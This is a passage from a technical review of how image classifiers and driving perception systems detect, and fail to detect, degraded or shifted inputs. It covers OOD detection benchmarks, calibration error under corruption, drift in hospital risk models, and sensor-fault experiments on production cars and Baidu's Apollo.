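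The approach also worked on handwritten digits. Shifting the digits sideways changed neither the classifier's accuracy nor the average score, while rotating them changed both. But these results are averages over whole test sets, and a camera alarm may have to rely on far fewer images.

Even a detector that flags both dirt and new objects leaves the operator unsure what to do, since a dirty lens needs cleaning and a new type of vehicle may call for retraining. Jaziri and colleagues prove that a single score can't generally distinguish the causes. If a blurred car and a sharp image of a horse-drawn cart get the same score, replacing some blurred cars with carts in a stream of images doesn't change the distribution of scores. In their experiments, several detectors separated OOD images from ordinary CIFAR-10 images well, but the detectors' scores were much less useful for identifying the type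 of shift. Their own method keeps several measures of reconstruction error at many noise levels instead of one total.

### The "wrong questions" critique

Li and colleagues also argue that these detectors are not suited to finding new classes. Feature-based detectors measure whether an image's features are far from those in the training data, and logit-based detectors measure whether the model is unsure which known class to choose. Neither measures the probability that the image came from a different distribution.

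The features of four ImageNet classifiers were tested by training an "oracle" for each, a linear classifier that learned from labeled features of both normal and OOD images. Real detectors don't have such labels. The oracles still could not fully separate the hardest OOD set from normal images, which suggests that the features lacked some of the necessary information, although a nonlinear oracle might have found more of it.

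Much of the useful information in the features was hard to exploit. When Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis detector to the most informative directions, its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But they needed OOD examples to choose those directions, and directions chosen for one OOD set made detection worse on others. Tuning a detector on examples of mud may therefore make it worse at detecting other OOD inputs.

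Logit-based detectors mistook normal images for OOD ones and also missed OOD images. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, which makes the classifier unsure which label to choose. The AUROC for separating these photographs from images of new classes was only about 60. Pictures of striped textures produced about the same uncertainty as normal images. Across 14 networks, an average of more than 60% of OOD images passed as normal at the usual 95% cutoff.

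Larger models reduced these errors slowly, and even a large vision model pretrained on internet-scale data had more than 5% error that Li and colleagues attribute to indistinguishable features. Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about the model's parameters. That uncertainty shrinks as healthy training data accumulate, so more healthy data made OOD detection worse in Li and colleagues' experiment.

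A density model can fail even when it describes healthy data perfectly. In one example, healthy readings follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD readings follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A correct density model has no information about the direction of the fault, so it scores readings far below zero as suspect even though the fault only pushes readings upward. Its AUROC is about 86. Moving the model's mean toward minus infinity makes it a terrible description of healthy data, but it then ranks readings by size and reaches an AUROC of 92, the best possible here.

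Most of these experiments use new classes, so they don't show that the same detectors must fail on blur or noise. Degradation can also disturb the features a classifier uses for its ordinary task, and a detector could measure that disturbance.

### The Invisible Gorilla study

Guo and Song's driving experiment showed that the position of dirt affects how much harm it does. The color of an artifact can also affect whether a detector finds it. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 detectors in 3,795 configurations on medical and industrial images. In the main experiment, they trained networks to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, using only photographs without ink marks, rulers or color charts. They then tested the detectors on photographs with ink or charts, sorted by color.

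Most detectors did better when the mark resembled a lesion. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. This contradicts the common assumption that images less like the training data are easier to detect. Anthony and colleagues named the effect after a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit.

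To check that color was the cause, they digitally recolored the charts, and most detectors again did worse on colors unlike a lesion's. They also trained networks to recognize enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, where the heart looks bright, and added a square covering 1% of each test image. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was on average 6.3% lower for the darkest square than for the brightest. When they retrained the networks on X-rays with artificially darkened hearts, dark squares became easier to detect than bright ones.

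On the skin images, feature-based detectors lost an average of 7.1 points of AUROC when the mark's color was unlike a lesion's, compared with 1.5 points for confidence-based ones. This is partly because color changes tended to move the features in directions where healthy images already vary a lot, and the Mahalanobis distance gives those directions little weight. Removing five color-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several detectors. Varying the colors during training had mixed effects, and the strongest variation reduced classification accuracy by 5.5 points.

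Purple ink marks reduced the classifiers' accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink marks by 9, though neither color resembles a lesion. The detection results may also be optimistic, because Anthony and colleagues report each detector at its best-performing setting, which an engineer without OOD examples couldn't identify. Color affected detection only when the marks were small. Anthony and colleagues left out color charts covering 10% or more of the image because detectors caught those easily whatever their color.

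### Results on corrupted images

Kozyra and Reinert tested ten detectors on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 types of corruption to CIFAR-10 images at five levels of severity. The detectors' average AUROC ranged from 54 to 63 on these images, compared with 71 to 85 on the usual sets of new classes. Kozyra and Reinert's own score had done well on test-set averages, but on single corrupted images it reached 62, slightly below the energy score.

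The results varied by corruption type. The table shows the AUROC of four of the detectors. ODIN is a variant of softmax confidence that rescales the logits and slightly alters the image before scoring it.

| Corruption | Softmax confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 53 | 54 | 54 | 49 |
| JPEG compression | 55 | 56 | 52 | 51 |
| Fog | 62 | 64 | 53 | 69 |
| Gaussian noise | 63 | 65 | 63 | 44 |
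| Contrast | 69 | 72 | 58 | 80 |

If clean and corrupted images have Gaussian scores with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 63 flags only about 12% of corrupted images at a cutoff that passes 95% of clean ones. A detector with an AUROC of 54 flags about 7%, barely more than the 5% of clean images it flags by mistake.

Mondal and colleagues got much better results on ImageNet-C, where their 21 detectors scored between 47 and 88. The energy score reached 83, compared with 63 on CIFAR-10-C. The two tests used different networks, image sizes and numbers of classes, so it's hard to say which difference explains the gap. Mondal and colleagues had tuned the detectors on new classes, which shows that a detector developed for semantic shift can also respond to corruption. On ImageNet-V2, which has newly sampled images with no added corruption, the detectors scored between 41 and 59.

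Both sets of results give one figure per corruption type or image collection, so they don't show the severity at which detection becomes possible. The object-detection test by Becker and colleagues separated results by severity. By the same Gaussian approximation, the best confidence score in that test, with a 95% cutoff, would catch about 6% of images at the mildest level and 29% at the strongest.

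A low detection rate at mild severity is acceptable if the model still works there. Aher's road-image test suggests that it doesn't always, since average confidence gave no warning before the object detector had lost 20% of its accuracy. The ink results also suggest this, because some of the marks that were harder to detect lowered accuracy by 9 to 20 points. These figures come from different tasks and can't be combined into a single curve of detection against accuracy loss, but they show that performance can fall substantially before a standard score responds reliably.

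### Testing for harmful shift without labels

Another approach tests whether the new data leave the model's answers uncertain. Saragih, Cao and Balaji (2025), in *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold*, describe the best-known version, Detectron, which Ginsberg and colleagues published in 2023. It works on a batch of new inputs and needs no labels for them:

1. Take the deployed classifier and a set of inputs on which it is known to generalize.
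2. Fine-tune copies of it to give the same answers on those inputs but different answers on the new batch.
3. Measure how often the copies manage to disagree with the original on the new batch.

If the new inputs resemble the old ones, the copies can't easily change their answers on one set without changing them on the other. If the copies disagree easily on the new batch, the old data do little to determine the right answers there, so the deployed classifier's answers are less trustworthy. Repeating the procedure on batches of healthy data shows how much disagreement to expect by chance, which lets an engineer set a false alarm rate.

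According to Saragih and colleagues, Detectron performs best among such methods when fewer than 100 samples are available. Their successor to Detectron uses a generative model to produce neural network weights, and they report that it detects harmful covariate shift better than the closest comparable baseline.

A hundred images is about three seconds of video, but consecutive frames contain much less information than the same number of separate scenes. Fine-tuning new classifiers for each batch also takes time and computing power. The method would therefore suit a nightly check of a fleet's recordings better than a real-time alarm in a moving vehicle.

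Disagreement is also an imperfect sign of error. Detectron assumes covariate shift, so it can't be relied on to detect a change in the correct answers. It could also miss a smear that hides a pedestrian and leaves what looks like an empty road. The healthy data contain many empty roads, so the copies have to agree with the original that this one is empty too.

### What benchmark corruptions leave out

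CIFAR-10-C applies one type of corruption at a time to unrelated images. A dirty lens affects every frame until someone cleans it, so a monitor can accumulate evidence across frames. At an AUROC of 63, averaging the scores of about 30 independent images would raise the detection rate from 12% to 80% while keeping the false alarm rate at 5%. At an AUROC of 54, reaching 80% would take about 320 images. Benchmarks that score images one at a time therefore understate what a monitor could detect over a whole drive.

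Real frames are not independent, however. A long gray tunnel may produce hundreds of low scores through a clean lens, and averaging them won't remove the error. Researchers would have to test a monitor on long recordings that include difficult scenes without degradation to find out how many frames it needs. CIFAR-10-P, a companion set to CIFAR-10-C, contains sequences in which an image gradually moves, rotates or blurs. Kozyra and Reinert's detectors averaged between 52 and 61 on it, but that test too scored images individually.

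Real degradation also mixes causes, as when a camera at dusk produces images with both low contrast and more noise. In Kozyra and Reinert's results, ODIN tended to score low-contrast images as more anomalous than clean ones, with an AUROC of 80, but images with Gaussian noise as less anomalous, with an AUROC of 44. The two effects could partly cancel, so an image with both problems might be harder to detect than one with low contrast alone.

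## Benchmark tests of confidence as accuracy declines

A model's confidence could serve as an alarm if it fell as much as accuracy, even if it couldn't identify an image as unusual. If a dirty lens reduced the accuracy of a car's image classifier from 90% to 70%, and the classifier's confidence also fell to about 70%, the car would have a reason to slow down. In benchmark tests, confidence usually falls, but by less than accuracy.

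### Computing the calibration error

The usual measure of this gap is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, often 15 bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

The sum runs over the bins, *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in bin *b*, and *N* is the total number of answers.

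Suppose a classifier labels 100 images taken through a clean lens, then 100 images of the same scenes taken through a dirty one. For simplicity, its confidence is always either 96% or 80%.

| Lens | Answers at 96% | Of these, right | Answers at 80% | Of these, right | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75 | 70 | 25 | 20 | 90% | 92% | 2 points |
| Dirty | 50 | 40 | 50 | 30 | 70% | 88% | 18 points |

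With the clean lens, 93.3% of the answers in the upper bin are right, 2.7 points below their confidence. The bin holds three quarters of the answers, so it adds 2 points to the calibration error. The lower bin adds nothing because 80% of its answers are right, which matches their confidence. With the dirty lens, the gaps are 16 and 20 points and each bin holds half the answers, so the calibration error is 18 points. Accuracy is 20 points lower than with the clean lens, but mean confidence is only 4 points lower.

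### The 2019 benchmark

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of how well methods of estimating confidence work when the data shift. They corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs in 16 ways, at five intensities each. Accuracy and calibration got worse as the corruption grew stronger.

One of the methods was temperature scaling, the standard correction for overconfidence. It divides a network's logits by a constant *T* before the softmax. Engineers choose *T* on held-out clean data, and a value above 1 lowers confidence. Temperature scaling kept ECE low on clean and mildly corrupted images, but ECE rose considerably as corruption increased.

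Ensembles, which average the probabilities from several separately trained networks, did best under strong corruption. The tests used ten networks, although five gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't improve calibration under medium or strong corruption, so extra size alone didn't explain the result.

### Why confidence lags behind accuracy

Training rewards features that stay the same when irrelevant details change. If a degraded image produces nearly the same features as a clean image of a car, the network will return nearly the same confidence, whether or not the degraded image shows a car.

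*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested networks on satellite and aerial images degraded with artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. Networks pretrained on satellite and aerial imagery had more stable features than networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, averaging 0.82 against 0.61 on a similarity scale where 1 means that degradation left the arrangement of the features unchanged. They also produced more than twice as many errors that combined high confidence with a large change in features (14% of test images, against 6%). The link between stable features and overconfidence is only a correlation, and one network, Panopticon, had stable features but was the least overconfident of all.

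Softmax adds to the problem because its outputs must sum to one across the known classes, leaving no probability for "cannot tell". As a result, dirt that lowers all the logits by the same amount does not lower confidence.

Ordinary training also tends to raise confidence. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tracked ECE while training image classifiers and fine-tuning a language model. ECE reached its lowest point early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. The standard training loss keeps pushing the probability of each correct label toward 100%, even for ambiguous examples.

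Temperature scaling can't correct for a shift that was absent from the data used to choose *T*. With two classes, a temperature of 1.2 lowers a confidence of 96% to 93%. If a dirty lens means that only 80% of those answers are correct, matching confidence to accuracy would take a temperature of about 2.3. Lehmann and colleagues chose temperatures on 400 clean images per dataset. At medium cloud severity, the average ECE of the networks pretrained on satellite and aerial images was 40.0 points before temperature scaling and 40.3 after.

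### Sharp images of unfamiliar subtypes

In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) studied a shift that leaves image quality intact. They trained networks to recognize broad categories from some subtypes and tested them on others. For example, a network might learn the category "dog" from certain breeds and then be tested on a breed absent from its training data, for which the right answer is still "dog".

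On CIFAR-100, ImageNet and BREEDS, a set of tests built for this purpose, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points and mean confidence by 7 to 16. On ImageNet, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common network, fell from 91% to 61% and its confidence from 93% to 82%, so its ECE rose from 2.5 to 21.7 points. This resembles the dirty-lens example. The shift was milder on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, where the training data covered more than 3,000 species. Accuracy there fell by 7 to 13 points and confidence by 2 to 4.

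Su and colleagues also corrupted images of the familiar subtypes and estimated the severity at which ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it did on the unfamiliar ones, about 28 points on average. At that severity, confidence fell by an average of 17.3 points, about 60% as much as accuracy. On the unfamiliar subtypes it fell by 9.9 points, about 35% as much. Confidence is therefore a better warning of accuracy lost to corruption than to unfamiliar subtypes, but it falls less than accuracy in both cases.

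Overconfidence was worst for categories with few subtypes in the training data. In another experiment, Su and colleagues raised the number of subtypes per category from one to four while keeping the number of training images per category fixed. The difference in ECE between unfamiliar and familiar subtypes shrank from 31 points to 23. An engineer limited to a fixed number of training images would do better to include more kinds of vehicle than more pictures of each kind.

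### Confidence that is too high and confidence that no longer ranks

In the dirty-lens example, confidence is too high, but answers with higher confidence are still more likely to be right. Answers at 96% confidence are right 80% of the time, and those at 80% confidence are right 60% of the time. Lowering the two confidence values to 80% and 60% respectively would bring the expected calibration error (ECE) to zero.

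Suppose instead that 35 of the 50 answers in each group are right. Accuracy is still 70%, mean confidence 88% and ECE 18 points. A correction can again bring ECE to zero, this time by assigning 70% to every answer, but confidence then can't be used to tell which answers to distrust. If the system acts only on the more confident half of its answers, it is right 80% of the time in the original example and 70% of the time in this one.

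Su and colleagues found that confidence was less well calibrated on unfamiliar subtypes and worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. A temperature chosen on familiar subtypes reduced ResNet-50's ECE on the unfamiliar ones by 18% to 57%. A temperature chosen on the unfamiliar subtypes closed most of the remaining gap, but using it requires knowing which inputs are unfamiliar. AUROC, here the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, fell by 15 to 18 points on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and BREEDS. Rescaling can't reverse this drop because it changes the confidence values but not their order.

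Lehmann and colleagues tested the ranking by letting each network abstain on the 10% of images where it was least confident. On clean images this raised the accuracy of the remaining answers. As severity rose, the gain shrank to zero, and for a few networks it became slightly negative.

Part of this decline follows arithmetically from the lower starting accuracy. Average accuracy under the heaviest cloud was 15%, so using a perfect ranking to discard ten wrong answers out of every hundred would raise it only to 16.7%. On clean images, where average accuracy was 84%, the same step would raise it to 93%.

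A second measure in the study covers every possible rate of abstention and equals 0 for a perfect ranking. It rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at medium cloud severity, where accuracy was 34%. A random ranking would score about 0.15 at the clean-image accuracy and 0.37 at the medium-cloud accuracy. The networks' score was therefore roughly a quarter of the random score on clean images, half of it at medium severity, and 70% of it under the heaviest cloud. The ranking got much worse, but it kept some value after the gain from abstaining on 10% had nearly disappeared.

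### Drift over years in hospital risk models

A severity grid damages a fixed set of images without changing the correct answers. Gradual drift in a working system can also change how inputs relate to outcomes. For example, better treatment can lower the death rate among patients with the same test results. Hospitals are a good place to study this because they eventually learn what happened to most patients.

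Medical researchers describe a risk model's ranking with the c-statistic, which for yes-or-no outcomes is the same as AUROC. They describe its calibration by fitting a line:

log-odds of the actual outcome = intercept + slope × log-odds of the predicted risk

A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. If the slope is 1, a negative intercept means predictions are too high overall. *Perioperative risk scores* explains that a slope below 1 means predictions are too extreme. For instance, with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.58, about 78% of patients with a predicted risk of 90% would have the event, and about 22% of those with a predicted risk of 10% would have it.

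*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* summarizes an early long-term study that Davis and colleagues published in 2017. They built several models of acute kidney injury from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals, including logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, and tested them on patients admitted through 2012. The c-statistic stayed near 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk. Over the same period, the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, even though patients were getting older and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes.

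The same article describes drift in EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers applied it to more than 317,000 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The overestimate therefore grew from 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points, or about a third of a point a year. A year-on-year comparison could easily miss a change that small, yet by the end the model predicted 2.7 times as many deaths as occurred.

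Follow-up studies have distinguished which parts of calibration change. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* examined a Polish intensive-care registry from 2010 to 2020. When its model was tested on later patients, it still ranked them well by risk and the slope stayed near 1, but the intercept shifted and the model predicted too many deaths. The study calls this level drift, which a hospital can correct by re-estimating the baseline risk. In structural drift, the weights of individual predictors become wrong and the hospital has to refit the model. Many of the weights did change between periods, but the changes partly offset one another.

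The slope can also be wrong. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* (2026) reports a high c-statistic of 0.88 on 152 later patients, but a slope of 0.58 and an intercept of −1.23. The predictors and the rate of severe thirst had not changed detectably, so an alarm based on input drift would probably not have triggered. The sample is small, and a low slope after a short interval may come from overfitting in the original model rather than from drift.

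*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organization. The models stayed the same throughout the study, but calibration drifted in all four systems, often before any detectable decline in ranking performance. Missing inputs and late-arriving data gave earlier warning than patient outcomes, which took time to reach the records. The decline was more closely associated with changes in hospital workflow than with changes in the patient population.

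In most of these cases, the models still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but their predicted risks drifted away from the actual risks. A hospital that audits only the c-statistic, which measures ranking, would therefore find little wrong. But if it treats everyone whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed cutoff, it will treat more and more patients whose actual risk is below that cutoff. The hospital can correct this using only recent outcomes, so the problem is easier to fix than the loss of ranking in the satellite tests.

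### Pretrained models and new training methods

Overconfidence under shift varies between models. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) cites work by Wiles and colleagues showing that larger models and larger pretraining datasets tend to improve both accuracy and calibration on shifted data. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that fit this pattern. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a standard network trained from scratch had an ECE of 23.5 points, while three transformers pretrained on ImageNet had between 5.5 and 8.4. The transformers also classified 85% to 90% of the corrupted images correctly, compared with 74% for the standard network, so part of their calibration advantage is that they lost less accuracy.

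Su and colleagues found that pretraining made confidence more responsive to falling accuracy. With a backbone pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy on unfamiliar subtypes fell about as much as it did without pretraining, but confidence fell by 14.5 points instead of 11.2. ECE rose by 12.8 points instead of 19.2.

In the satellite tests, the networks pretrained on satellite and aerial images had an average ECE of 40 points at medium cloud severity, compared with 24 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. The two groups were equally well calibrated on clean images. The cause of the gap is uncertain because the groups also differed in architecture and size, but pretraining on images from the same field as the task does not guarantee better calibration.

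Modeling uncertainty only at the final layer had mixed results in the same study. Ensembles of five final layers helped somewhat at medium severity but increased ECE by 2.7 points for one network, Prithvi, under the heaviest cloud. Unlike the separately trained networks in the 2019 benchmark, the five layers all used the same features, so they could not recover information those features had lost. A Gaussian-process classifier, which represents uncertainty about the function it has learned, roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

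Other methods change the training itself. Zhang and colleagues removed fine detail from a share of the training images, because networks often rely on textures that corruption destroys. Used alone, this made the network underconfident on clean images. They therefore computed two gradients at each training step, *g* for the main objective and *c* for calibration on unfiltered images. Where the two conflict, meaning that *g* · *c* is negative, the method replaces *g* with

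*g* − (*g* · *c* / ‖*c*‖²) *c*

This removes the part of the update that would worsen calibration on clean images. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the full method lowered ECE from 23.5 to 9.0 points and slightly raised accuracy. It needs no advance examples of the corruption.

Xie and colleagues instead keep a copy of the model from early in training, when it is best calibrated. As training continues, extra loss terms penalize the model for moving too far from the copy's probabilities and from probabilities derived from the copy's features. The researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B, an older and fairly small language model, on easy science questions. In tests on harder science questions, ECE fell from 18.3 to 9.3 points and accuracy fell by about 2 points. On commonsense questions, ECE fell from 25.4 to 12.5 points and accuracy rose by 1 point.

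These are large improvements, but an average gap of 9 to 12 points remains. A lower ECE also doesn't mean that confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones any better, since lowering every confidence value by the same amount could produce much of the gain.

### When calibration survives a covariate shift

Calibration doesn't have to break down whenever the inputs change. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, derive an exact condition for covariate shift, in which each input keeps the same probability of each correct answer. Let *X* be an input, *Y* the correct answer and *S* the model's confidence. Calibration carries over from the old data to the new if and only if, for every confidence value *s*,

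average of *P*(*Y* | *X*) over old inputs with *S* = *s* = average of *P*(*Y* | *X*) over new inputs with *S* = *s*

The proof uses the fact that a group's accuracy is the average of its members' individual probabilities. For example, among all the clean images that a detector labels "pedestrian" at 80% confidence, half might have a true probability of 90% and half 70%, so 80% of the labels are right. If all the new images at that confidence have a true probability of 80%, the detector is just as well calibrated on them, however different they look. If their average is 60%, it is overconfident by 20 points. The two sets of inputs therefore don't need to match overall for calibration to carry over. Many earlier methods reweighted the old data to try to make them match.

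Dong and colleagues turn the condition into a training loss that penalizes differences between the two averages. To use it, an engineer has to retrain the model with unlabeled inputs from the new conditions and estimate *P*(*Y* | *X*) for those inputs. The estimate comes from an extra output layer trained on the old labeled data, so it may be wrong on new inputs.

The relation between inputs and answers must also stay the same, and a dirty lens can change it. If a smear hides a pedestrian so completely that the image looks like an empty road, a pedestrian is more likely to be present given that image than with a clean lens. The relation can also change for the hospital models, because better care changes the outcome for patients with identical records.

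Dong and colleagues tested the method on three collections of handwritten and photographed digits, training on two and treating the third as the new data. When the new data were photographs of house numbers, ECE for a small network fell from 61.9 to 21.5 points. Calibrating the same network with labels from the new data reduced ECE to 1.0.

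## Sensor-fault experiments on automated driving systems

Benchmarks score a model's output one image at a time, but a car processes that output in several more steps before acting on it. These steps can compensate for a missed pedestrian or turn a small loss of image quality into a crash. To find out which happens, researchers have introduced faults into the sensors of complete driving systems, in simulators and in real cars.

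### From sensor to driving decision

Wan, Keen and colleagues (2025), in *VALISENS*, describe a typical chain of processing. VALISENS is a German research system that combines sensors on two test cars with sensors at the roadside. Its sensors include cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The data pass through four steps:

1. **Detection.** A detector for each type of sensor draws boxes around cars, cyclists and pedestrians.
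2. **Tracking.** A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into moving objects.
3. **Fusion.** The system matches the objects from different sensors and merges them. It relies mostly on the camera for an object's type, the lidar for its shape and the radar for its speed. It then estimates how likely each object is to exist and drops those below a cutoff.
4. **Planning.** The driving software chooses a path and speed around the objects that remain.

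A tracker can keep following an object when the detector briefly misses it. Suppose a dirty lens makes the detector miss a pedestrian in 30% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that any given five frames in a row all miss the pedestrian is only 0.2%, so a tracker that keeps an object through four missed frames will seldom lose the pedestrian. But a smear stays in the same place on the lens, so it can hide the pedestrian for enough frames in a row that the tracker drops the object.

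A detection cutoff can turn a small drop in confidence into a missed object. If dirt on a sensor lowers the estimated probability that a pedestrian exists from 55% to 45%, and the cutoff is 50%, the system drops the pedestrian from its list of detected objects. Small steering errors can also accumulate, because each one moves the car and the camera then takes its next image from a slightly wrong position. Tests on recorded images leave this effect out, because the next image is the same whatever the model does.

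### Partial faults of cameras, lidar and radar

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts sensor faults by cause into five categories: hardware, environmental, calibration, software and synergistic. The table gives examples from the first three.

| Cause | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Dead pixels, damaged lens | Weakening laser, worn scanner | Weakening amplifier, failed antenna elements |
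| Environmental | Glare, raindrops, condensation, fog | Fog, dirt on the window, pulses from other lidars | Dirt on the cover, echoes that create "ghost" objects |
| Calibration | Drifting focus, wrong color balance | Drift with temperature, shifted mounting | Misaligned antenna |

Software faults include lost frames and processing delays that leave a radar's object list out of date. Synergistic faults combine several causes, such as a worn lidar scanner operating in fog. Possenti and colleagues assign hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262, and environmental ones to ISO 21448.

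A basic health check would detect lost frames but miss most of the faults in the table, as it misses mud on a lens.

### What faults do to a single sensor

Wan and colleagues tested an object detector on camera images taken through a clear lens, a broken lens and a lens partly covered by a leaf. They measured mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its boxes are right. mAP fell from 0.65 with the clear lens to 0.54 with the broken one and 0.28 with the leaf. Each figure comes from only 50 to 60 samples. Because a crack and a leaf are different faults, the results don't show how severe either must be before detection gets worse.

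The same team repeatedly heated and cooled cameras, a standard way to speed up aging, and found no significant gradual loss of sharpness. They therefore designed their camera monitor to detect dirt, ice, fogging, bad weather and image sensor defects.

Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of faults in *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, a Virginia Tech Transportation Institute study for the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. They mounted cameras, radars and lidars on a car and drove it toward and around a second car. They placed clear panels in front of the cameras and lidars, with treatments such as sealant to imitate tree sap, or sandblasting to imitate pitting and scratches. The radar panels carried materials such as road tar, spruce needles, epoxy, and body filler over metal mesh, which imitates a bad bumper repair.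 They applied most treatments at low, medium and high levels.

The heaviest sandblasting reduced the points one lidar received from the target car, about 13 meters away, from 2,050 to 62. Most treatments left the camera's maximum detection range unchanged, but shellac at any level stopped it from detecting the target in three of the four driving maneuvers.

One radar tracked the target better through the heaviest layer of filler and mesh than through the lighter ones, perhaps because the heavy layer blocked weak, confusing reflections. Across the radars, the treatments changed the strength of the returned signal more than the measured position of the target. A radar can therefore locate a car correctly while becoming less able to detect fainter objects.

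### Production cars with degraded radar

The Virginia Tech team then tested three production cars, each with a forward radar and a windshield camera. They covered the radar with a treated panel, left the camera clear and drove at 25 mph toward a soft dummy car. A car without a fault should sound a collision warning and then brake automatically.

| | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Vehicle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
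| Tests with degraded radar | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Tests in which warning and braking both failed | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Dashboard message about the sensor | After about 15 minutes, in a repeat test | Never | Yes, although both functions still worked |

Collision warning and braking always worked or failed together, so on Vehicle 1, a partial loss of radar signal removed all protection against the stopped car.

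To find out whether Vehicle 1 could diagnose the fault, Stowe and colleagues covered its radar with the thickest layer of steel-reinforced epoxy and repeated the test. After about three runs, or 15 minutes, the dashboard reported that collision warning, emergency braking and cruise control were unavailable. Thinner layers of the same material had already disabled warning and braking, so the driver had probably been without both during that time and had not been notified.

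Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, continued to work on all three vehicles in every test with degraded radar. Stowe and colleagues suggest that this is because the system has more time to detect and track a car it is following and also uses the camera. This could mislead drivers, who may reasonably assume that emergency braking works too when they see cruise control keeping its distance.

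The team also covered the windshield cameras of Vehicles 1 and 3 to test lane detection. Vehicle 1 failed to detect the dashed left lane line about 60% of the time even with its camera uncovered. An alarm that triggers only when lane detection falls well below its usual level is less able to catch a fault on such a road, because the usual level is already low.

On Vehicle 3, a medium layer of sealant caused fewer errors than a thin or a thick one. These results come from one run per condition, so some of the irregularity may be chance. The braking tests used the lowest speed at which the functions would activate, and a degraded radar that detects a stopped car soon enough at 25 mph may detect it too late at 60 mph.

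### Faults in a system that combines camera and lidar

In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied Apollo, a self-driving system from the Chinese company Baidu that fuses camera and lidar data. They simulated 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults, each in 100 traffic scenarios, and repeated the experiment ten times. A safety violation could be a collision, blocking another road user, speeding, running a red light or failing to reach the destination. They counted a violation only if Apollo drove the same scenario without one when its sensors had no faults.

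| Sensor | Fault | Average violations in 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Mist on the lens | 0.2 |
| Camera | Tilted camera | 0.6 |
| Camera | Dust on the lens | 1.8 |
| Camera | Raindrops on the lens | 10.2 |
| Camera | Mud spots on the lens | 24.9 |
| Camera | Broken lens | 34.2 |
| Lidar | Electrical noise | 51.0 |
| Lidar | Lost laser beams | 60.8 |
| Lidar | Rain, snow or mud on the lidar | 85.8 |
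| Lidar | Tilted lidar | 95.0 |

Apollo tolerated slight camera faults well, and Tian and colleagues attribute this to the lidar data filling in what the camera lost. The results for tilted sensors support this explanation, since Apollo measures distances mainly with lidar. But the experiment didn't test a version of Apollo without lidar, so it didn't measure how much the lidar contributed.

The lidar can't correct errors in information that only the camera provides, such as the color of a traffic light. When a fault gave the images a reddish tint, Apollo classified green lights as red and stopped in traffic. With a yellowish tint, it classified yellow lights as green and drove through.

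A search algorithm adjusted the details of each fault, such as the size and position of the mud spots, to make violations more likely, and random settings produced fewer violations. The numbers in the table are therefore not estimates of how often such faults cause violations on the road. The low numbers are more informative than the high ones because they stayed low despite the search. For dust, the search found fewer than two violations in 100 scenarios.

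Tian and colleagues also conclude that Apollo tolerates lidar aging fairly well, because lost beams and electrical noise caused fewer violations than other lidar faults. They suggest that such a system can adapt as the lidar slowly gets worse. This seems too generous, because more than half of the scenarios still produced a violation and the short drives couldn't test adaptation to slow change.

### Detector quality and driving failures

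A common way to judge a fault is to measure how much it harms the detector. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) tested how well this measure predicts failures on the road, using a Volkswagen Passat with two separate driving systems. In one, a neural network turned camera images directly into steering commands. The other detected obstacles with lidar and planned a path around them.

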